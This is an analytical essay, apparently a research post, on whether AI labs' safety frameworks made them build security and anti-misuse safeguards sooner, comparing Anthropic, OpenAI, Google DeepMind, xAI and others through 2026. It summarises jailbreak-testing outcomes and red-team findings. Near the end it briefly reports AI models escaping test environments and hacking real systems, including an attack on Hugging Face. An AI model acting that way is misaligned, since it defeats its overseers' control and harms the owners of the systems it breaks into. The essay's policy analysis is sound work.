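Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that crosses the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks should have "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with added protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and staff who look for intruders around the clock. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes this as a higher bar than before but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgment with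 little outside accountability.

SL3 applies only once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once it can replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers. Google DeepMind's examples of what SL3 might add include ways to stop one person from getting access alone and to prevent data from leaking out. Those are roughly the two-person approval and outbound limits that Anthropic installed for a model that might help with weapons. Google DeepMind asks for less security for such a model because it reasons, much like Karnofsky, that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves.

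Google DeepMind can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company argues that its recommendations will do little for society unless the whole field follows them. A manager there therefore has less reason to fear that a missing control will delay a model than a manager at Anthropic had in 2025.

That doesn't mean Google's weights are easier to steal. Google DeepMind relies on security infrastructure it shares with the rest of Google, which had to protect email and search long before anyone wrote a safety framework. It says its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels, but it gives only examples of possible controls, which don't show which ones protect its models. If outsiders could compare the two companies and found Google's weights at least as secure, they would have good evidence that a company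 can reach that standard without a strict commitment. Even then, Anthropic may have needed such a commitment more, because it started much smaller and had fewer existing defences.

### A deadline set by a discovery

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They judged that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards "several years out", but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

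This case is unusually clear because the companies disclosed roughly what they would have done otherwise. If the old plan was to finish at the end of 2029, the new target is about two and a half years earlier. Nobody has published a comparable figure for ASL-3. If Anthropic released the security plan it had in August 2023, outsiders could see which controls were already planned and when they were due.

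The companies attributed the change to the discovery and to the US government's call for a faster switch, not to a capability threshold. Two developers with quite different safety frameworks set the same deadline in response to the same threat. A commitment was not necessary to bring an expensive security project forward by years. The companies acted because their staff had seen a specific danger for themselves, but most security planning has to proceed without such direct experience.

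The frameworks may have helped indirectly, since they have encouraged developers to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. But cryptographers attack each other's systems anyway, and a company with a powerful model would probably have tried it on encryption sooner or later.

### Protection at the end of 2026

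Most of the recent public evidence about Anthropic's security comes from the company itself, which redacts some details to avoid helping attackers. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of further improvements by July 1, 2027. It explains that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. Karnofsky feared the company had neglected these ordinary fixes in favour of outbound limits.

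In May 2026 Anthropic moved resources from more ambitious research to these repairs. This postponed part of a project to simulate its work under extreme security, with isolated networks, which it then doubted would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that by the autumn the company had built prototype environments and tested how much they would slow people down, but had given little attention to the matching physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. To guard against sabotage, it has also built a tool that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

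The following month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the next generation of models would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company had therefore delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

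Eighteen months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic did not consider its security good enough for the model it wanted to build next. It was also willing to hold up training for security, even though its policy no longer made a general promise to do so. This makes it more believable that the company would have done much of its earlier security work without that promise, although the people who decided to hold up training had spent years working under the old policy.

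## Developers and risk areas with and without a commitment

Other developers can roughly indicate what Anthropic would have done without a commitment. They worked with similar technology in the same years, but their commitments were later, weaker or absent. If commitments lead to earlier safeguards, developers with earlier and stricter commitments should have protected their models sooner relative to the danger those models posed.

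Biological misuse offers the most dates. The table below includes DeepSeek as a leading Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models' weights.

| Developer | Framework published | Model reached, or might have reached, the threshold | Stronger safeguards live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (reference) | September 19, 2023 | May 22, 2025 | May 22, 2025 | None |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | July 17, 2025 | July 17, 2025 (early version in April) | None |
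| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | August 1, 2025 (later ruled out) | August 1, 2025 | None |
| xAI | August 20, 2025 | August 20, 2025 (strong biology ability reported) | November 17, 2025 (stronger filter) | Up to 3 months |
| Meta | By December 2025 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | None by December 2025 | No threshold | – | – |

The three gaps of zero show that the companies followed their rules, but not when they finished the safeguards or whether they would have finished them later without a rule. Each company announced that a model might be dangerous on the day it released that model with new safeguards, and each company chose that day. If the safeguards had been late, the company could have delayed the launch or judged that the model was still below the threshold.

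The spacing of the dates is more informative, because the three companies published their frameworks over eight months but switched on their safeguards within 71 days of one another. The gap between the two steps was 20 months for Anthropic, 19 for OpenAI and about 14 for Google DeepMind. If publishing a framework had started the work and the work took every company 20 months, Google DeepMind would have finished in January 2026. Instead, each company acted when its models became good enough at biology to worry it, which happened at about the same time for all three. If-then commitments are meant to work this way, since they depend on a capability rather than a date. But the companies might have acted at the same time without any commitments.

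### OpenAI's first "High" model in biology

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold and was acting as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

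OpenAI's safeguards start with training the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. A fast classifier then checks every conversation for biology and passes any it finds to a second model, which assesses how dangerous the answer is and can block it. Automated systems and human experts also look for users who keep trying to get dangerous help, and OpenAI can ban these users or report them to the police.

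| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Safe answers to hard prompts written by experts | 87.9% (earlier model: 77.9%) |
| Training | Safe answers to risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% (earlier model: 90.5%) |
| Fast classifier | Share of biology content it catches | 96.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Share of dangerous content it catches, on hard examples | 83.8% |
| Reasoning monitor | Share of its alarms that are correct, on hard examples | 64.7% |

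On the hard examples, the reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous exchange in six, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI deliberately included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor should do better on ordinary attempts. The figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because each company wrote its own test.

OpenAI also had sixteen testers with relevant doctorates attack the system. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk limits. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the system card.

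In another test, people with scientific training outside biology took quizzes about producing two biological agents. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the AI agent's help and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with help and 37.8% without. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The main protections were therefore running on all of the agent's traffic at launch. OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access, and until it was ready, the protections also restricted legitimate researchers.

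### An early start at OpenAI

The better evidence about timing comes from three months before the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, which it judged to be below the threshold, but it expected later models to cross it soon. It wrote, "In preparation, we are intensifying our investments in safeguards." It had already installed a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology, though its framework did not yet require the full set of protections. In a simulation using 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not let attackers change tactics after being blocked.

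In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reported that early versions of the whole plan were running on o3 and other models. The company had used them to improve its filters and "work out the kinks" in human review. Supporters of if-then commitments had predicted this kind of early start, and here it happened at a company other than Anthropic. OpenAI measured how close it was to a published threshold and spent more as it got closer.

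OpenAI was describing its own conduct, and it also gave another reason, writing that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. Staff who believed that would have watched the same test results and used the same filters even without a written framework. The threshold may have added a shared signal for when to hurry, but OpenAI's documents don't show what managers would have done without one.

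They also leave some doubt about whether the full safeguards came in time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, found it roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that did not depend on gathering information from many sources. On ten very hard questions that did depend on this, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside assessment, also describes the agent's performance on OpenAI's tests as similar to o3's. If the agent was over the threshold, o3 may have been close to the threshold since April, with only the early version of the safeguards in place.

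### Google DeepMind's false alarm

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the new model reached the company's "alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give early warning, and it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level too. It released the model with filters, a slower system that reviews past conversations with help from weapons experts, and penalties for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the written case for the model's safety before launch. The card gives no figures for the filters' performance to compare with OpenAI's.

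Three months later the company decided that the model had not reached the critical level after all. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that the company's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not trigger the alert. In the meantime, the company had changed its definition of the critical level from significant help to an attacker with few resources to additional expected harm "at severe scale" in particular scenarios. It considers the new definition better calibrated to the real world.

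According to Google DeepMind's later assessment, its safeguards came before the danger. The company added them because its tests were inconclusive and its procedure was to add protections when it could not rule the danger out. A more accurate test in August would have given it less reason to do so. This is some of the better evidence that the form of a commitment affects when developers add safeguards, although a cautious company might have treated an unclear result the same way without a commitment.

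Google DeepMind kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. The revised alert did not require this, so the company evidently had some reason other than the threshold. But keeping a filter takes much less work than building one, so we can infer little from this decision about whether Google DeepMind would have built it by August 2025 unprompted.

### Late commitments and missing ones

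xAI comes closest to a capable developer that worked without a finished framework. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul pledge to publish one. On July 17, 2025, the same day OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its system card, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without any public safety report. Weaker technology doesn't explain the difference. In the comparison that Google DeepMind published two weeks later, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on a very hard general exam and OpenAI's o3 scored 20.3%.

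xAI (2025) published its full framework on August 20, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the same date. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical review, the company reported that Grok 4 was strong in biology and chemistry, so the case for its safety depended on safeguards against misuse. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) announced "a new and more robust input filter model". The wording implies that an older filter existed, so the three months in the table are the delay before a better one, and not a period without any protection.

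On these dates, xAI was the last to finish its framework and the last to report its safeguards, which supporters of if-then commitments can reasonably count in their favour. But xAI was younger than its rivals and had less experience running a large public product, and whatever makes leaders slow to write a safety framework may also make them slow to build safeguards. xAI's safeguards may also have been in place earlier than these dates suggest, because its report is missing and a filter can run for months before anyone describes it publicly.

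xAI's later actions are no easier to interpret. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under a newer framework, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on safeguards for both biology and cyberattacks. In a later post on biosecurity, xAI promised wider testing and better monitoring, citing its models' growing capability and independence. These steps look like xAI catching up after making a commitment, but the company had also recently become subject to California's SB 53.

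Meta's promise is harder to trigger than OpenAI's. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021. Suppose a new model from each company gives a novice the same help, and a rival's public model already provides it. OpenAI's model would count as High, but Meta could argue that its own had added nothing unique. A company can therefore have a biological threshold and a promise to stop development at the critical level, yet face much less pressure to build safeguards as the industry's models improve.

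None of the twelve developers in that comparison is Chinese, so DeepSeek had no published threshold that could have pushed it to build safeguards earlier. It would still be a poor control group because it publishes its model weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without a separate classifier. Meta faced the same limit with the models it released openly. If an open model is easier to misuse than ChatGPT, the cause could be the lack of a commitment or the open weights. Even the strictest commitment would not have let DeepSeek copy OpenAI's filters without changing how it releases models.

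### What outside testers measured

The companies' figures come from different tests, so the most useful comparison is from people who attack many systems in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer nearly as well as one with no safeguards.

Testers found a jailbreak for every system they examined, but the effort required varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Davies (2025), who works on these tests, gave other comparisons in a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*. Some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others from different companies took about five hours. On one model, jailbreaking took about five hours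 for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Simple, widely known attacks worked on some recent systems.

These results rule out the possibility that safeguards would have improved without commitments simply because models became more capable. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of a company's defences depends mostly on how much effort and money it puts into them. A commitment is one thing that can change how much a company decides to invest.

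The institute doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't check whether the five-hour models belong to companies with strict commitments and the 30-minute ones to companies without. The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours may reflect a difference between two companies rather than one company's progress. Davies also called attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and which tricks they already know, and he said his team's attacks had grown more sophisticated as defences improved. If so, attack time understates how much the defences improved.

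### Copying between developers

All these comparisons assume that one company's commitment affects only that company. Anthropic hoped its commitment would also influence other companies. In its February 2026 review of the old policy, it counted among the successes that some other companies had built bioweapon classifiers resembling its own.

If Anthropic is right, comparing it with its rivals understates the effect of its commitment. Suppose that without the commitment, Anthropic and a rival would both have finished a strong classifier in month 30. Because of the commitment, Anthropic finishes in month 20. The rival has promised nothing, but it copies the published design and finishes in month 22. Comparing the two suggests that the commitment saved two months, when it saved ten months at Anthropic and eight at the rival.

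The timing partly fits this explanation. Anthropic published its classifier design in January 2025, and OpenAI introduced its biology monitor in April. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May, and OpenAI followed in July and Google DeepMind in August. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) mentioned Anthropic's step alongside OpenAI's plans, so by June rivals and reporters had a public example to compare OpenAI with.

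But OpenAI also drew on its own earlier work. It described the April monitor as similar to one it had built to check generated images. In July it wrote that its work on biological and chemical risk went back more than a year, which puts the start well before Anthropic's paper. Its July 2025 system ran a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one on whatever looked suspicious, and Anthropic later adopted a similar arrangement in the redesign it reported the following year. Anthropic may have copied OpenAI, or the two teams may have independently found the obvious way to save computing power.

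The companies also learn from the same outsiders. Davies's team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, finding attacks and helping to defend against them. These testers can pass general lessons between developers even if neither reads the other's framework. The more knowledge the companies share, the less their safeguards will differ because of their commitments.

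### Biology compared with cyberattacks

Comparing two risks within one company removes some of these problems, because the company's wealth, leaders and lawyers are the same for both. Ten of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison name cyberattacks as a risk but treat it differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes cybersecurity one of its three tracked categories and requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the High threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep assessing, and version 3.0 dropped the reference in February 2026.

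Anthropic protected its models against biological misuse first, with its ASL-3 classifiers, as we would expect if thresholds lead developers to build safeguards. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that the commitment led to the safeguards.

OpenAI's record weakens the case that commitments led to earlier safeguards. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, but the layered system it launched in July 2025 was for biology. It rated ChatGPT agent below High for cyberattacks, and in the spring it had described lighter cyber measures, such as monitoring for serious threats and disrupting high-priority attackers. In the summer of 2025, the company with a cyber threshold and the company without one had both built their most elaborate filters for biology. A distant threshold seems to have had little effect on what engineers built.

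The threshold mattered more once models reached it. In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its first High rating for cyberattacks and activated at least some of the associated safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI treated its new models as High in both areas and gave this as its reason for applying the safeguards it had developed for the earlier GPT-5.6 release. OpenAI thus introduced its strongest protections in the order in which its models reached the thresholds, about seven months apart, though this may also simply be the order in which the models became dangerous.

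At Google DeepMind the warnings came in the reverse order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro setting off the alert for cyberattacks before any model set off the one for weapons. The company responded with some protections and more frequent testing. In August 2025 it prepared a fuller set of safeguards for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level in that area, while it had concluded that the model was still below the critical level for cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cyber test but none of the 13 in a newer one, and the company again judged that the model had reached only the alert level. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, quotes the same verdict from the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's effort followed where its models stood relative to the critical level more closely than it followed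 the order of the warnings.

Cyber safeguards may also lag because they are harder to build without annoying customers. Security engineers who test a company's defences are valuable customers, but they ask many of the same questions as criminals. Google DeepMind lets Gemini 3 Pro answer general questions about attack techniques if the information is easy to find and the request doesn't target a particular organisation. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, so filters for biological risks can be much stricter. The UK institute gives this as one reason safeguards are uneven across risks. Even if Anthropic had written identical promises for both risks, its cyber filter would probably have come later or blocked less.

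By 2026, companies were also settling cyber thresholds together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among members on where those thresholds should lie and which protections should follow. It was published in the same month that Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy. Anthropic could still follow its competitors' practice without promising to, and it had already built some protections, such as its early filters against biological misuse, before any policy required them.

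## What happened after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026. If the threat of a pause had been driving its safeguard work, that work should have weakened afterward, but little should have changed if the work was driven by public goals and the staff's own convictions. The next nine months are the closest thing to an experiment on this question, because the company stayed much the same apart from the dropped commitment.

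Comparing the months before and after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February is an imperfect test of the commitment's effect. By Karnofsky's account, staff had already lost their urgency about ASL-4 before the change. Some of the effect of the threat of a pause may therefore have worn off before February, and the comparison would miss it.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic grades itself on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which cover security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy. The penalty for missing a goal is having to explain the failure in public. Mowshowitz read the new policy as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

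The other replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Under the July 2026 policy, each report must assess how dangerous the company's models are, whether they have crossed any thresholds, and which Roadmap goals the company failed to meet. Once a report describes a protection, Anthropic must keep it in place or disclose the change. Karnofsky's colleagues had already faced similar pressure from the safeguards reports when they wanted to change the classifiers.

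The pressure depends on who can read the full report. Until July, the policy promised an unredacted copy to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now at least 200 employees get one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The policy also calls for an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

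In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also judged that if they did, its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Publishing that second judgment gives the company some reason to improve its safeguards before the next report.

Anthropic had started writing such reports under the old policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to assess the risk of sabotage by every clearly more capable model, because it was having more trouble ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Anthropic published the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, two weeks before it dropped the pause commitment.

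### Which goals Anthropic met

By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had met its first two goals, which were to start two ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report on how long to keep user data. The table lists the other goals with target dates and their status in early December.

| Goal | Target | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate its work under extreme security | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" achieved |
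| Build a tool that checks which weights produced an answer | September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Achieved (announced July 8) |
| Check training against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bounty programme does | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6, 2026 |
| Propose rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Not yet due |
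| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Propose ways to govern the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic's record looks good, but the company chose the goals and assessed its own progress. It came closest to missing its goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had promised a systematic check of its training data. It tried one on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Under the looser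 goal, Anthropic could drop a useless check that a binding rule might have kept going, but it could also retire the part on which it had fallen short.

The postponed security project is the most direct evidence about the effect of the pause commitment. Ten weeks after dropping its requirement for security against states, Anthropic delayed its experiment with extreme security by four and a half months. We would expect this delay if the threat of a pause had been driving the work. But Anthropic used the resources for ordinary security repairs, so it may have been doing as much security work as before.

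The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that a public goal can work without a threat behind it. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. By October it had built an automated attacker and compared it with the people in its bounty programme on eight questions about biological weapons, using each of three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. No launch depended on this work, and the company finished it almost three months early. However, the models available to automate the attacks were also improving quickly, which may have helped more than the deadline did.

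After finishing its report on user data, Anthropic began a major project to change its practices but set no new public goal for it. It wrote that other internal processes would provide "adequate forcing functions". This supports the sceptics' view that at least some safeguard work goes ahead without a public promise.

### Crossing a threshold without having to stop

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner notes that Anthropic had warned in an earlier version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

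Under the July policy, Anthropic can cross this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, its effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. To double that pace, the developer would have to achieve 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a single year.

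The policy required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. It called for ambitious security projects, central records of AI development, systematic alignment assessments, a better way of finding jailbreaks than the bounty programme, and Risk Reports with outside review. Most of these were already Roadmap goals. The central records were not due until January, so at least one protection planned for this threshold was unfinished when Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

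The policy's remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do, and one of them applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei wrote later that month that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic probably did not think it had such a lead.

At this point Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) would have required security against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic was far from meeting that requirement in October 2026, so under the old rule it would almost certainly have had to stop, use its escape clause or rewrite the policy.

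Williams and Freund had relayed Anthropic's argument that such a burdensome rule tempts a company not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. The November statement fits that argument, because Anthropic made it based on a forecast once doing so placed little burden on the company. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus.

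### The delays of November 2026

Twenty days later, Amodei announced delays that the policy had not required. Anthropic would delay the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the release pause was meant to let safety and security keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

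*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also recently moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Outsiders rarely get such figures, and these directly contradict the prediction that safeguard work would shrink once no launch formally depended on it.

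A company can therefore delay a release until a safeguard is ready without having promised to. Since April, Anthropic's policy had stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it did so. The decision may also restore some of the old incentive to build safeguards early, because Anthropic's engineers have now seen weak classifiers delay a launch and have reason to expect it to happen again, even if the policy doesn't require it.

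The cost of the delays is harder to determine. Amodei called them costly, but the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it.

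Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group considers this a slight underestimate. Security staff still get six more weeks before the training run begins. The group expects more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. It estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks.

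These delays also count against Anthropic. A forcing function is supposed to make a developer finish the safeguard by the time the model is ready, but in November the company had models it wanted to launch and classifiers it considered too weak for them. If it had moved the engineers in the spring, it might not have needed to hold back any models. The delays protected the public, but they are a failure if the test is whether safeguards arrive early.

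One possible explanation is that Anthropic had set neither a demanding public standard nor a date for the safeguard that was late in November. The Roadmap's goals covered finding jailbreaks and investigating attacks, but none specified how robust the classifiers had to become. The policy required only that they be at least as good as the first generation. The old policy had set a standard for biological weapons, which Anthropic met in May 2025. But it set no such standard for cyberattack filters, so if the 2026 shortfall was in those filters, the old policy would probably not have prevented it.

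Late safeguards don't prove that people were working less hard, either. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A team working as hard as before can fall behind if models improve faster than anyone planned for. Anthropic may also have learned in October that its filters were weaker than it had thought, since an automated attacker that beats every human entry in a day or two is very good at exposing weaknesses.

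### What else changed in 2026

Over the summer, models from several developers, including Anthropic, escaped their test environments, and some hacked real systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei named the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in his September essay as one of two developments that had changed his mind about slowing down. The attack could therefore have influenced Anthropic's plans without being the immediate reason for the delay.

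Public pressure was also unusually strong. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. Days before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day trading began more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. The US government was pressing developers over their releases, and Amodei was asking Congress for new laws. He presented Anthropic's measures as showing that it believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, which gave the company a reason for restraint that it would not have had in a quieter year. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that are not obvious from outside.

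OpenAI is a rough comparison because it kept its pause rule that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cited both the Hugging Face attack and the warning signs about Astra, and the company reported a two-week pause in training. Anthropic, which no longer had such a rule, chose a longer delay. The delays affected different kinds of work, so their lengths are not a fair measure of caution, but they give no sign that OpenAI was more willing to stop than Anthropic.

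When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, it had spent two and a half years under the old policy. It still had a Responsible Scaling Officer, a team that knew how to build classifiers, and managers used to asking whether the safeguards were ready. If these were results of the commitment, it could still have been influencing decisions in November. That influence may fade as staff leave and the company grows, in which case nine months is too short to see the effect of removing the commitment.

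Amodei still thinks a threat of this kind works. Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways for the government to slow AI development. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up. Amodei preferred the second because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland and his colleagues favour limits on computing power, partly because they see no way to avoid disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. Amodei's preferred option is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.
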